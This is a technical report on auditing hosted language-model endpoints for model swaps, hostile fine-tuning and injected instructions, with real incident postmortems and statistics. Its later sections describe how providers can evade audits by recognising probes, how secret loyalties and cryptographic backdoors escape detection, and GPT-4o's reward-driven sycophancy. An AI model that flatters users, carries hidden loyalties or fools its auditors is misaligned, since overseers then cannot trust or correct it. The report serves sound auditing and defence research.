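The auditor can start with a *fresh session*, a new run of the same task without the earlier conversation. If the refusals came from a line planted in a page the agent read earlier, they should stop, because that line is no longer in its context. Changed weights would still affect the new session.

She can also remove the agent's memory and harness in steps. She opens a new session with the memory intact, then one with the memory emptied, and then sends the task straight to the endpoint with the declared system prompt and no harness. If the refusals stop only when she empties the memory, something in it was probably causing them. If they stop only when she bypasses the harness, the fault is in the harness or the prompt it loads. If they never stop, the cause is on the provider's side and could be the weights, the serving software or any instructions the provider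 adds. The agent's decisions vary by chance, so she needs many runs at each step.

Comparing agents that use the same endpoint can help distinguish a change of weights from injected instructions. A change of weights should affect every agent at about the same time, while a web page containing planted instructions affects only the agents that open it.

Which probes changed also helps identify the cause. A swap usually changes almost every answer, while fine-tuning mostly changes answers near the training subject but also slightly shifts even the log probabilities returned for the one-letter prompt "x". Instructions injected through a product page can't affect a prompt that the auditor sends straight to the endpoint. If the refund decisions change but the log probabilities for "x" don't, the weights are probably the same, although light LoRA training could escape this check.

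If an open-set identification test finds that another known model fits the answers better, that points to a swap. A release note or a signed deployment event that matches the date of the change suggests that the operator authorised something that day, but it could have been new weights, a new prompt or new software.

| Observation | Swap | Fine-tuning | Injection | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
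| Fresh session | Deviation stays | Deviation stays | Deviation goes | Poisoned memory or an altered system prompt brings the instruction back; a provider diverts only some sessions |
| Peers on the same endpoint | All change | All change | Only exposed agents change | The provider changes only some accounts; all agents load one altered prompt |
| Probes that moved | Nearly all | Mostly those near the training subject | Those the instruction concerns | The substitute is a close relative; the instruction changes the style of every answer |
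| Another known model fits better | Yes | No | No | The auditor has no reference for the substitute; heavy training hides the model's origin |
| Matching deployment record | No, if secret | Yes, if announced | No | The provider doesn't announce an ordinary update; the dates match by coincidence |

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines an observation with what the auditor believed beforehand. If $H$ is a possible cause and $E$ is the observation, then

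$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'}P(E\mid H')\,P(H')}$$

The numbers here are invented. Before investigating, the auditor sees a 70% chance that an ordinary update caused the deviation, 20% that an injection did, 8% that a model swap did and 2% that hostile fine-tuning did, meaning further training intended to do harm. She estimates a 90% chance that the deviation would disappear in a fresh session if an injection caused it, and a 5% chance if anything else did.

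| Cause | Before | If the deviation vanishes | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 70% | 16% | 85% |
| Injection | 20% | 82% | 3% |
| Swap | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Hostile fine-tuning | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |

For an injection, the product of the two probabilities is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The four products add up to 0.22, so the probability of an injection, given that the deviation vanished, is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%. A vanished deviation is 18 times as likely under an injection as under any other cause, which changes the odds from 4 to 1 against an injection to 4.5 to 1 in favour.

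A fresh session can't separate a model swap from hostile fine-tuning, because each possible result is equally likely under both. The swap remains four times as probable as hostile fine-tuning whether or not the deviation persists. Suppose it persists and the auditor then runs an identification test. She expects the test to favour another model with probability 0.75 if the model was swapped and 0.05 otherwise. If it does favour another model, the probability of a swap rises from 10% to 62%.

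A deployment record can undo an apparently strong conclusion. Suppose the deviation vanishes in a fresh session, and the auditor then learns that the operator released an update on the day the deviation began. She expects the dates to match with probability 0.6 if an ordinary update is the cause and 0.1 if it isn't. The probability of an injected instruction falls from 82% to 46%, and an ordinary update becomes slightly more likely, at 53%. This calculation assumes that the two observations are independent given the cause. She couldn't treat a second fresh session as new evidence in the same way, because whatever made the first one misleading would probably affect the second.

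The results are no more reliable than the likelihoods, and the figure of 0.05 is the most doubtful. Several companies have explained what caused real changes in their systems, so we can check whether the observations would have pointed to the same causes. The companies had the logs, but they also had an interest in protecting their reputations.

### A software bug that looked like an injection

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model:

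- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
- On 26 March it released code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

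The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so starting a fresh session would have fixed it. An auditor who relied on the numbers above would have put the probability of an injection at 82% and searched for a planted instruction that didn't exist. If she had allowed a 20% chance that an ordinary update would cause this kind of fault, the figure would have been 55%, giving her much more reason to look for other causes.

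Bypassing the harness would have been more informative. Anthropic reports that its API, which developers use to query the model directly, was unaffected. An auditor who sent the same tasks to the API and set the reasoning effort herself should have found nothing wrong with the model.

The agent's habits could also have suggested a swap. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. Methods such as LIDAR identify models by habits of this kind, and here a habit seems to have changed because of settings and software. (Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report.)

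Anthropic was slow to find the causes partly because many of its own staff used different builds of Claude Code from the public one, and because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company identified the harmful prompt instruction by *ablation*, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop that an earlier, narrower set of evaluations had missed. Ablation gives much more direct evidence of a cause than the observations in the table, but only somebody who controls the prompt can do it.

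### Altered prompts that survive a fresh session

The fresh-session test would have failed in the other direction with Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI gave the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

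An unauthorised line in a system prompt is a lasting injection, so the deviation would have persisted in a fresh session. The auditor in the worked example would then have lowered the probability of an injection from 20% to 3%, even though an injection was the cause.

She can reduce this error by treating lasting injections separately from temporary ones. If she thinks that half of all injections are lasting, and that only 5% of those disappear in a fresh session, then a deviation that persists in a fresh session leaves the total probability of an injection at 12%. That is still low, but high enough to justify checking the system prompt. The content of the answers was a better clue in this case, because a political subject in an answer about baseball looks more like the effect of an instruction than of an ordinary swap.

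In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction included in the system prompt by mistake and said the underlying model wasn't at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instructions quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* include one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The behaviour therefore depended on users' posts as well as the prompt, and an auditor who sent only polite questions might have missed it. It's debatable whether this counts as an injection, since the instruction was left over from xAI's own code.

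In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which model version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### A repair that pointed to the wrong cause

After GPT-4o became overly agreeable in April 2025, Willison (2025) compared leaked system prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the later one told it to avoid flattery. Willison took the earlier wording to be the cause, and an OpenAI employee had also publicly blamed the system message. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase wasn't responsible, and that others had pointed out it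 was in the prompt long before the problem began.

The real cause was the training update mentioned earlier. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

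The new prompt reduced the flattery, but this was poor evidence that the old prompt had caused it, because a prompt can suppress a habit that comes from training. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to run the old and new weights under one prompt, and then one set of weights under both prompts. Outsiders couldn't do this because they had no access to the weights, but they could check when a phrase was added to the prompt. A phrase that was there long before the behaviour changed was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

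Most of the observations in the table would have pointed to the right cause. The flattery appeared in new conversations and across many users, and there was no sign of another company's model. The deployment record was less helpful, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. An auditor who saw no announcement might have wrongly ruled out an ordinary update. The memory test could also have misled her. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, so emptying the memory might have reduced a problem that came mainly from training.

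OpenAI's own tests had the same limitation as an auditor's probes, which can detect changes only in the subjects they cover. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company launched the model even though some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off.

### Three faults at once

The bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025 would have been hard to fit into any single row of the Bayesian table. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to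 go there too.

If each new conversation had an independent 16% chance of going to a wrong server, starting a fresh session would have removed the problem 84% of the time. A provider that diverted 16% of conversations to a cheaper model would produce the same pattern. If the worked example uses a likelihood of 0.84 instead of 0.05 for a swap, the probabilities after the deviation vanishes are 64% for an injection and 24% for a swap.

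Repeating the fresh session helps distinguish the fault from a planted page. In 20 new sessions at the worst hour, the auditor would have had a 97% chance of seeing the fault at least once, while a planted page that she never reopened should have no further effect. At the original rate of 0.8%, the chance of seeing the fault would have been only 15%.

The other two faults began in late August. One made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second, a compiler bug, could remove the most probable token from consideration. Its effects were irregular, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Stray Thai characters point quite strongly to an error in how the software selects tokens, since there is no obvious reason why a retrained model or a planted instruction would produce them.

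An auditor could also have traced most of the trouble to Anthropic's own service by sending enough requests to Claude there and on Amazon's and Google's platforms, then comparing the results. Anthropic says neither of the other platforms had the second or third fault. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic had complete deployment records but didn't immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. The change seemed routine, and users were experiencing different faults, so their complaints didn't suggest a single cause. The Claude Code incident also had three causes, and the first two overlapped. The worked example assumes exactly one cause, so an auditor should apply it to each symptom separately, such as the foreign characters, and not to a general impression that quality has declined.

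None of the explained incidents was a model swap or hostile fine-tuning. This only weakly supports the high prior for ordinary changes, because a company that secretly swapped models would be unlikely to publish an account of it. The prior should also depend on the provider. For cheap resellers, the audits described earlier would justify a much higher probability of a swap than 8%.

### Deliberate degradation by several methods

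Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a measure that cuts across all these categories, and what followed its announcement. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic stated that its terms of service prohibited using the model for "frontier LLM development". If a classifier detected such use, the service would silently degrade the model's behaviour. The methods could include changing the prompt, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA) and *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal states to push its answers in some direction.

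A changed prompt would resemble an injection, and the fine-tuning would resemble drift. A steering vector would resemble neither, because it adds no text and changes no weights. It's also unclear whether any of these changes would have departed from the declared identity. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in general terms, but a customer wouldn't have known when it was affecting her.

After public criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision. The service now visibly switches to Claude Opus 4.8 when the classifier detects such a request. Because Anthropic discloses this switch, the declared identity includes Opus 4.8 for those requests.

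The observations in the table would have been little help in identifying the original method. The degradation would return in any fresh session on the same subject, and only customers doing that kind of work would notice it. Standard probes about refunds or random numbers wouldn't trigger the classifier. An auditor who happened to ask about training language models would find a deviation limited to one subject, which all three methods could produce. Forethought warns that a company could apply hidden changes of this kind to one group or even one person, and that outsiders would find them very hard to detect.

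### A new model with old habits

A plain swap can also be difficult to recognise if the agent keeps its history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through long series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. The harness stayed the same, and the new model received a record of its predecessor's reasoning and actions. They measured how far the new model moved towards its predecessor's habits with

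$$\pi_{X\to Y}=\frac{v_{X\to Y}-v_Y}{v_X-v_Y}$$

Here $v_X$ is the average value of some habit when the old model $X$ does all the tasks, $v_Y$ is the value when the new model $Y$ does them all, and $v_{X\to Y}$ is the value for $Y$ after it inherits $X$'s history. A result of 0 means $Y$ behaves as it normally would, and 1 means it behaves like $X$.

In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger one had a shift of 0.85, which corresponds to about 4.5 words. Some other habits moved less:

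| Habit in the shopping tasks | Small model | Large model | Shift with full history | Shift with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Share of reasoning steps that state a plan | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Share of sessions that repeat a search | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Searches per session | 2.92 | 3.77 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The researchers had chosen most of these habits because they distinguished the two models well, so an auditor might measure them too. An auditor who examined an ongoing session after a swap could easily conclude that the old model was still running. A fresh session with an empty history would show the new model's own habits, so the deviation would be larger there, whereas the table predicts only that it would persist.

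An auditor can also make the reverse error. Suppose a provider secretly uses model B for a week and then returns to the declared model A. In sessions that still contain B's replies, A may continue some of B's patterns. These disappear in a fresh session, which gives the auditor reason to suspect injected instructions, even though there are none and the declared model is running again.

These results come from a single run of each condition, with four open-weight models in the main experiments. The agents also had up to 120,000 tokens of history in context, while many products summarise old sessions or retrieve only parts of them. When Choi and colleagues replaced the full history with summaries, the new model generally kept more of its own habits, as the last column shows for one pair. LIDAR should avoid the problem because it starts each task in a new session.

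### Testing one detector on all three causes

None of the experiments described so far tested whether a detector could tell a swap, fine-tuning and an injection apart. Zhu and colleagues tried their rank-based test on all three, but it gives a single p-value, which doesn't identify the cause. LIDAR identifies only the model, and DriftNet tests only for injections. An auditor could run several of these together, but their separate error rates aren't enough to calculate how often the combination would identify the right cause.

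A fair experiment would make the three causes produce the same initial symptom, so that the detector has to use other evidence. Researchers could take the shop's agent and prepare a substitute model, a fine-tuned version and a planted instruction that each raise the rejection rate from 10% to 40%. The test cases should also include ordinary updates, harness bugs and instructions stored in memory, because a fresh session gives misleading evidence in those cases. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls, which here could be rounds of training or prompt edits that aren't supposed to affect refunds. The researchers would have to report the results for each cause separately, because with the priors in the worked example, a detector that always answered "ordinary update" would be right 70% of the time.

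## How many observations are needed and how often alarms are false

The number of answers an auditor needs depends on how different the two systems are, and for some pairs it is more than she can feasibly collect.

### A limit on every test

The limit depends on the total variation distance, the measure that B3IT uses to compare two sets of answers. For two answer distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

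$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_y\left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same set of answers. If the reference returns "7" 60% of the time and "3" otherwise, and the endpoint returns each half the time, the distance is 0.1.

Suppose the auditor collects $n$ independent answers from an endpoint that runs either the declared model ($P$) or a particular substitute ($Q$). Her test raises the alarm for some set $A$ of possible samples. The false alarm rate $\alpha$ is the probability of $A$ under the declared model. The miss rate $\beta$, which is one minus the power, is the probability under the substitute of a sample outside $A$. If $P^n$ and $Q^n$ are the distributions of whole samples, then

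$$\alpha+\beta=1-\left[Q^n(A)-P^n(A)\right]\ge 1-\mathrm{TV}(P^n,Q^n)$$

because no set of samples can have a larger gap than the total variation distance.

To get from whole samples to single answers, imagine drawing answers from the two systems in pairs, in a way that makes the two answers match as often as possible. Each pair then differs with probability $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ pairs differs is at most $n$ times that. If no pair differs, the two samples are identical and any test must give them the same verdict. Therefore

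$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-n\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This holds for every possible test, even if the auditor knows both distributions exactly. If the distance between them is 0.001 and she collects 100 answers, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, so a test with 5% false alarms has at most 15% power. Reaching 80% power at the same false alarm rate requires at least 750 answers. If she uses several prompts, she adds up their distances, so choosing prompts on which the systems differ helps a lot.

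Quantised copies are the usual example of near-identical models. Given one answer from either of two equally likely systems, the best guess about its source is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to make this guess for four models and their 8-bit versions, with 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier tells different models apart about 98% of the time. These results fit the low power that both tests described earlier had against 8-bit weights, but they don't prove that the distance is tiny, because a better classifier might find a difference.

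### Sample sizes

The bound gives a minimum, and the real requirement is often much higher. To distinguish two systems that give some answer with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the auditor needs roughly this many answers from each:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For 60% and 50%, the formula gives about 385 answers from each side, while the total variation bound requires only eight. The numbers differ because both systems often give both answers, so no single answer can show which system produced it. If she has a local copy and can measure its 60% as precisely as she likes, about 190 answers from the endpoint are enough.

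Now suppose the provider sends only a share $s$ of requests to the substitute. The gap between the endpoint and the reference shrinks in proportion to $s$, and the formula divides by the square of the gap:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Endpoint's rate of "7" | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,530 |
| 10% | 59% | 38,000 |
| 1% | 59.9% | 3.8 million |

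If the share of substituted answers is a tenth as large, detecting the substitution therefore takes about a hundred times as much data. Cai and colleagues measured the effect with Model Equality Testing on two Llama models with 70 billion weights. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

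The inverse-square rule applies when the substitute only changes how often a common answer appears. If the substitute always answers "42" and the declared model never does, a single "42" proves the substitution. If a tenth of requests are diverted, an auditor who collects 16 answers has a better than 80% chance of seeing at least one "42". This is a large part of why *API-TAIL*, which counts very surprising answers instead of comparing averages, can sometimes detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. An auditor checking for partial substitution should look for prompts with answers that one model gives and the other almost never gives before collecting a larger sample.

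### Behaviour that rarely appears

A harmful behaviour may appear in only a few requests. If it has probability $p$ on a random request, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears in 1 request out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability. If the behaviour does not appear in 30,000 random requests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still show the behaviour nearly 100 times a day.

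This assumes that she recognises the behaviour when she sees it, and that her requests resemble those of real customers. Zhu and colleagues let the share of diverted requests, $q(x)$, depend on the prompt $x$. If a provider diverts only coding requests, a million questions about random numbers won't reveal it. A *trigger*, a specific feature of the input that sets off hidden behaviour, can be rarer still. If it's a particular sentence that customers never write, random requests will almost never contain it.

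### Audits of models with a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how well auditors who can choose their prompts find behaviour of this kind. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while otherwise behaving normally. The researchers prepared three sizes of an open-weight model that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances. The behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in conversations written to produce those circumstances. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without them, and at most 1% of the time with a different politician.

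They applied five auditing techniques that need only text access, from asking the model directly to letting it write both sides of a conversation. The auditors worked with different amounts of information:

| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances, but not the politician | 0% |
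| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The researchers also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. Its scores for the prepared models were close to those for the untouched originals unless the researchers gave it both the politician and the circumstances. When it had both, a manual check found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could therefore have wrongly reported a loyalty.

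She can guard against this by repeating the audit with other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger did so on the middle-sized model with their five techniques, the right politician produced the behaviour in 18% of answers and four others produced it in 4% to 8%. This works for confirming a suspicion, but an auditor without one would need many more conversations. Testing 50 possible politicians in 20 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000.

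The study covers one kind of loyalty in fairly small models, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples were small. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones, so it may have been unusually narrow. That makes the audits' failure less surprising, though a real attacker might want a loyalty that narrow.

A cohort offers limited help here. The prepared models' word probabilities were very close to those of the originals on ordinary conversations. If somebody added a loyalty to a model already in service, a sensitive monitor such as log probability tracking might still detect the change in weights. But if the declared model had the loyalty from the start, a trusted copy would have it too.

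### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If random requests can trigger a rare behaviour, an auditor who sends enough of them will eventually see it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some hidden behaviour can't be found with any realistic number of requests, even if the auditor chooses them cleverly. They study classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change an application very slightly so that the model approves it.

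One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise, the output is the same as the original classifier's. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The theorem assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, no efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier can tell the two versions apart, whatever training method produced the original.

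Somebody who can read the code can see this construction's signature check, but a second construction hides its backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much recent cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, not for large language models, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

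"Undetectable" here means undetectable in a feasible amount of computing time. An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible signature. The theorems show that such backdoors can exist, but do not show how common they are.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels in the training data, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule for recognising its triggers. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure, which turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

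The proof is less useful to someone auditing a hosted endpoint, because the defender needs the weights and a supply of known triggers, and an auditor normally has neither. Kaneko also notes that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

### Noise from the serving system

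The calculations so far assume that an honest endpoint has one fixed distribution of answers. But its probabilities fluctuate slightly, because computers round numbers and so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, the common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding each small number in turn leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half a step.

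The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Parallel computing alone isn't the cause, since Thinking Machines found that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data always gave exactly the same result. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, the 1,000 runs that had produced 80 different completions all gave the same one. But according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), that software slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and can still give different results on different types of processor.

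Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point at 16-bit precision (BF16), compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision. Commercial services also differ in their software. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services at temperature zero and compared the answers with those from their own copies of two models. None matched exactly, so a test that required identical text would have rejected every service.

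Comparing distributions avoids most, but not all, of this problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities over 50 runs of each prompt, varying the other requests in the batch. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as five percentage points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved the most. A rise of 0.1 in one of two competing scores turns a probability of 50% into 52.5%, as in the earlier example, but turns 99% into only 99.1%.

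The pattern was similar across four models and four types of processor, with each model running on a single processor. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so an auditor can't assume that a busy server is noisier.

This noise is a problem for an auditor who asks for random numbers or colours, because the answers to those prompts have middling probabilities, which vary most. It matters little if she is looking for a gap of ten percentage points. But if only a tenth of requests are diverted to a substitute, the gap shrinks to one point. She could measure that gap precisely with 38,000 answers and still not know whether a substitute or an ordinary change in load caused it. If she tolerates gaps as large as the declared model's normal variation, she may miss this substitution.

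### When a thousand answers are worth 170

The sample sizes also assume independent answers. Answers collected in the same minute may share a server, a batch size and a routing decision. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, for example, a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. If answers come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers in the same group, the sample contains only as much information as

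$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 answers in 20 sessions of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session. Her effective sample is about 170, less than half of the 385 she needs to distinguish 60% from 50%. Longer sessions hardly help, because with 20 sessions the effective sample can never exceed 200. She needs more sessions.

Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. If she collects both the reference and the endpoint answers in this way and analyses them as independent, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of about 42%. She can prevent this by spreading her requests over many sessions and times of day, alternating between the reference and the endpoint, and treating each session as one unit. In a permutation test, that means shuffling whole sessions instead of single answers.

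Repeated prompts cause the same problem when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about requests in general. Each 0% in Lamerton and Roger's audits is based on 30 answers per model and technique, three to each of ten prompts. If the 30 answers were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. If the three answers to a prompt always agreed, the sample would be equivalent to only ten independent answers, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

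### Most alarms can be false

Even a test with accurate error rates can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, ten of which have a substituted model, and tests each agent once with 95% power and a 1% false alarm rate:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

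Only about 9% of the alarms are correct. The result is quite different where substitution is common. If 40% of a group of cheap resellers served the wrong model, more than 98% of the alarms from the same test would be correct. An auditor therefore can't interpret an alarm without some estimate of how common substitution is among similar systems. (Testing one system repeatedly adds further false alarms, as described earlier.)

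The company could retest the 110 or so flagged agents with new answers. If the errors in the two tests were independent, about nine substituted agents and one honest one would fail both, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But many false alarms have lasting causes, such as unusual hardware or a legitimate setting missing from the auditor's list. If half of the 100 honest agents failed for such reasons, those 50 would fail again, and only about 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A different kind of test is more useful for the second round because an honest agent is less likely to fail both tests for the same reason.

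A stricter threshold requires relatively little extra data. If the declared model answers "7" 60% of the time and the substitute 50%, a test with 95% power and a 1% false alarm rate needs about 870 answers from each model. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises this to about 1,500. Over 10,000 checks of an unchanged model, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 100 to one.

It is hard to establish that the real false alarm rate is that low. By the same arithmetic as for rare behaviour, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent audits of honest endpoints without a single alarm. The highest false alarm rate that *API-TAIL* showed on a plainly honest endpoint was 6.9%. At that rate, the company's 9,990 honest agents would produce nearly 700 false alarms.

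## Providers that adapt to the test, and proof that does not rest on behaviour

The calculations in the previous section assume that the provider treats an auditor's requests like anyone else's. But a provider that saves money by swapping models has a good reason to give auditors the declared model.

### From matching probes to a matching service

An auditor who concludes from a passed test that customers get the declared model relies on five premises:

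1. The endpoint's answers to the probes match the cohort's.
2. The test had enough power to detect any difference that matters.
3. The probes represent what customers ask.
4. The provider handles the probes in the same way as customers' requests.
5. The service stays the same after the audit.

A provider that can recognise the probes can defeat an audit even if the auditor collects more answers, uses a wider range of probes and repeats the audit. Suppose the provider diverts a share $s$ of customers' requests to a cheaper model, but recognises a share $r$ of the probes and always answers those with the declared model. The share of probes that reach the cheaper model is then $s(1-r)$. If $s$ is 50% and $r$ is 98%, only 1% of probes reach it. In the earlier example of a model that picks "7" 60% of the time, the auditor would then need 3.8 million answers from each side instead of about 1,530.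 If the provider recognises every probe, none reach the cheaper model, so no number of answers can reveal it.

The provider doesn't need to detect probes very accurately. If it mistakes 5% of ordinary requests for probes, it answers those with the declared model too and loses only 5% of its savings.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider could also tune a new configuration to give the old answers on the probes it expects. It could learn what to expect from public benchmarks, standard auditing practice or its own request logs. The provider would then treat every request the same way, but the answers to the probes would no longer be representative of the answers to other requests. They argue that even an unlimited number of queries wouldn't reveal the change, but this seems right only for the kinds of query the provider anticipated. They don't test this threat. Cai and colleagues have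 imitated the simplest fingerprint, which is the name a model gives when asked.

### Which tests failed

Cai and colleagues consider four tactics. The provider can serve a quantised copy, mix the copy's answers with genuine ones, recognise standard test questions and answer only those honestly, or withhold information such as log probabilities. Their experiments mainly cover quantised copies and mixtures:

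| Test | What the provider served | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 8-bit copies | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Questions about the model's identity | 8-bit copies | Family and developer only; under 5% success on size or precision |
| Model Equality Testing | 8-bit copies of smaller models | Power below 20%, usually near 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | A large model with 20% of answers from its 8-bit copy | Power of about 5% |
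| Benchmarks | 8-bit copies | Scores generally close to the original's |

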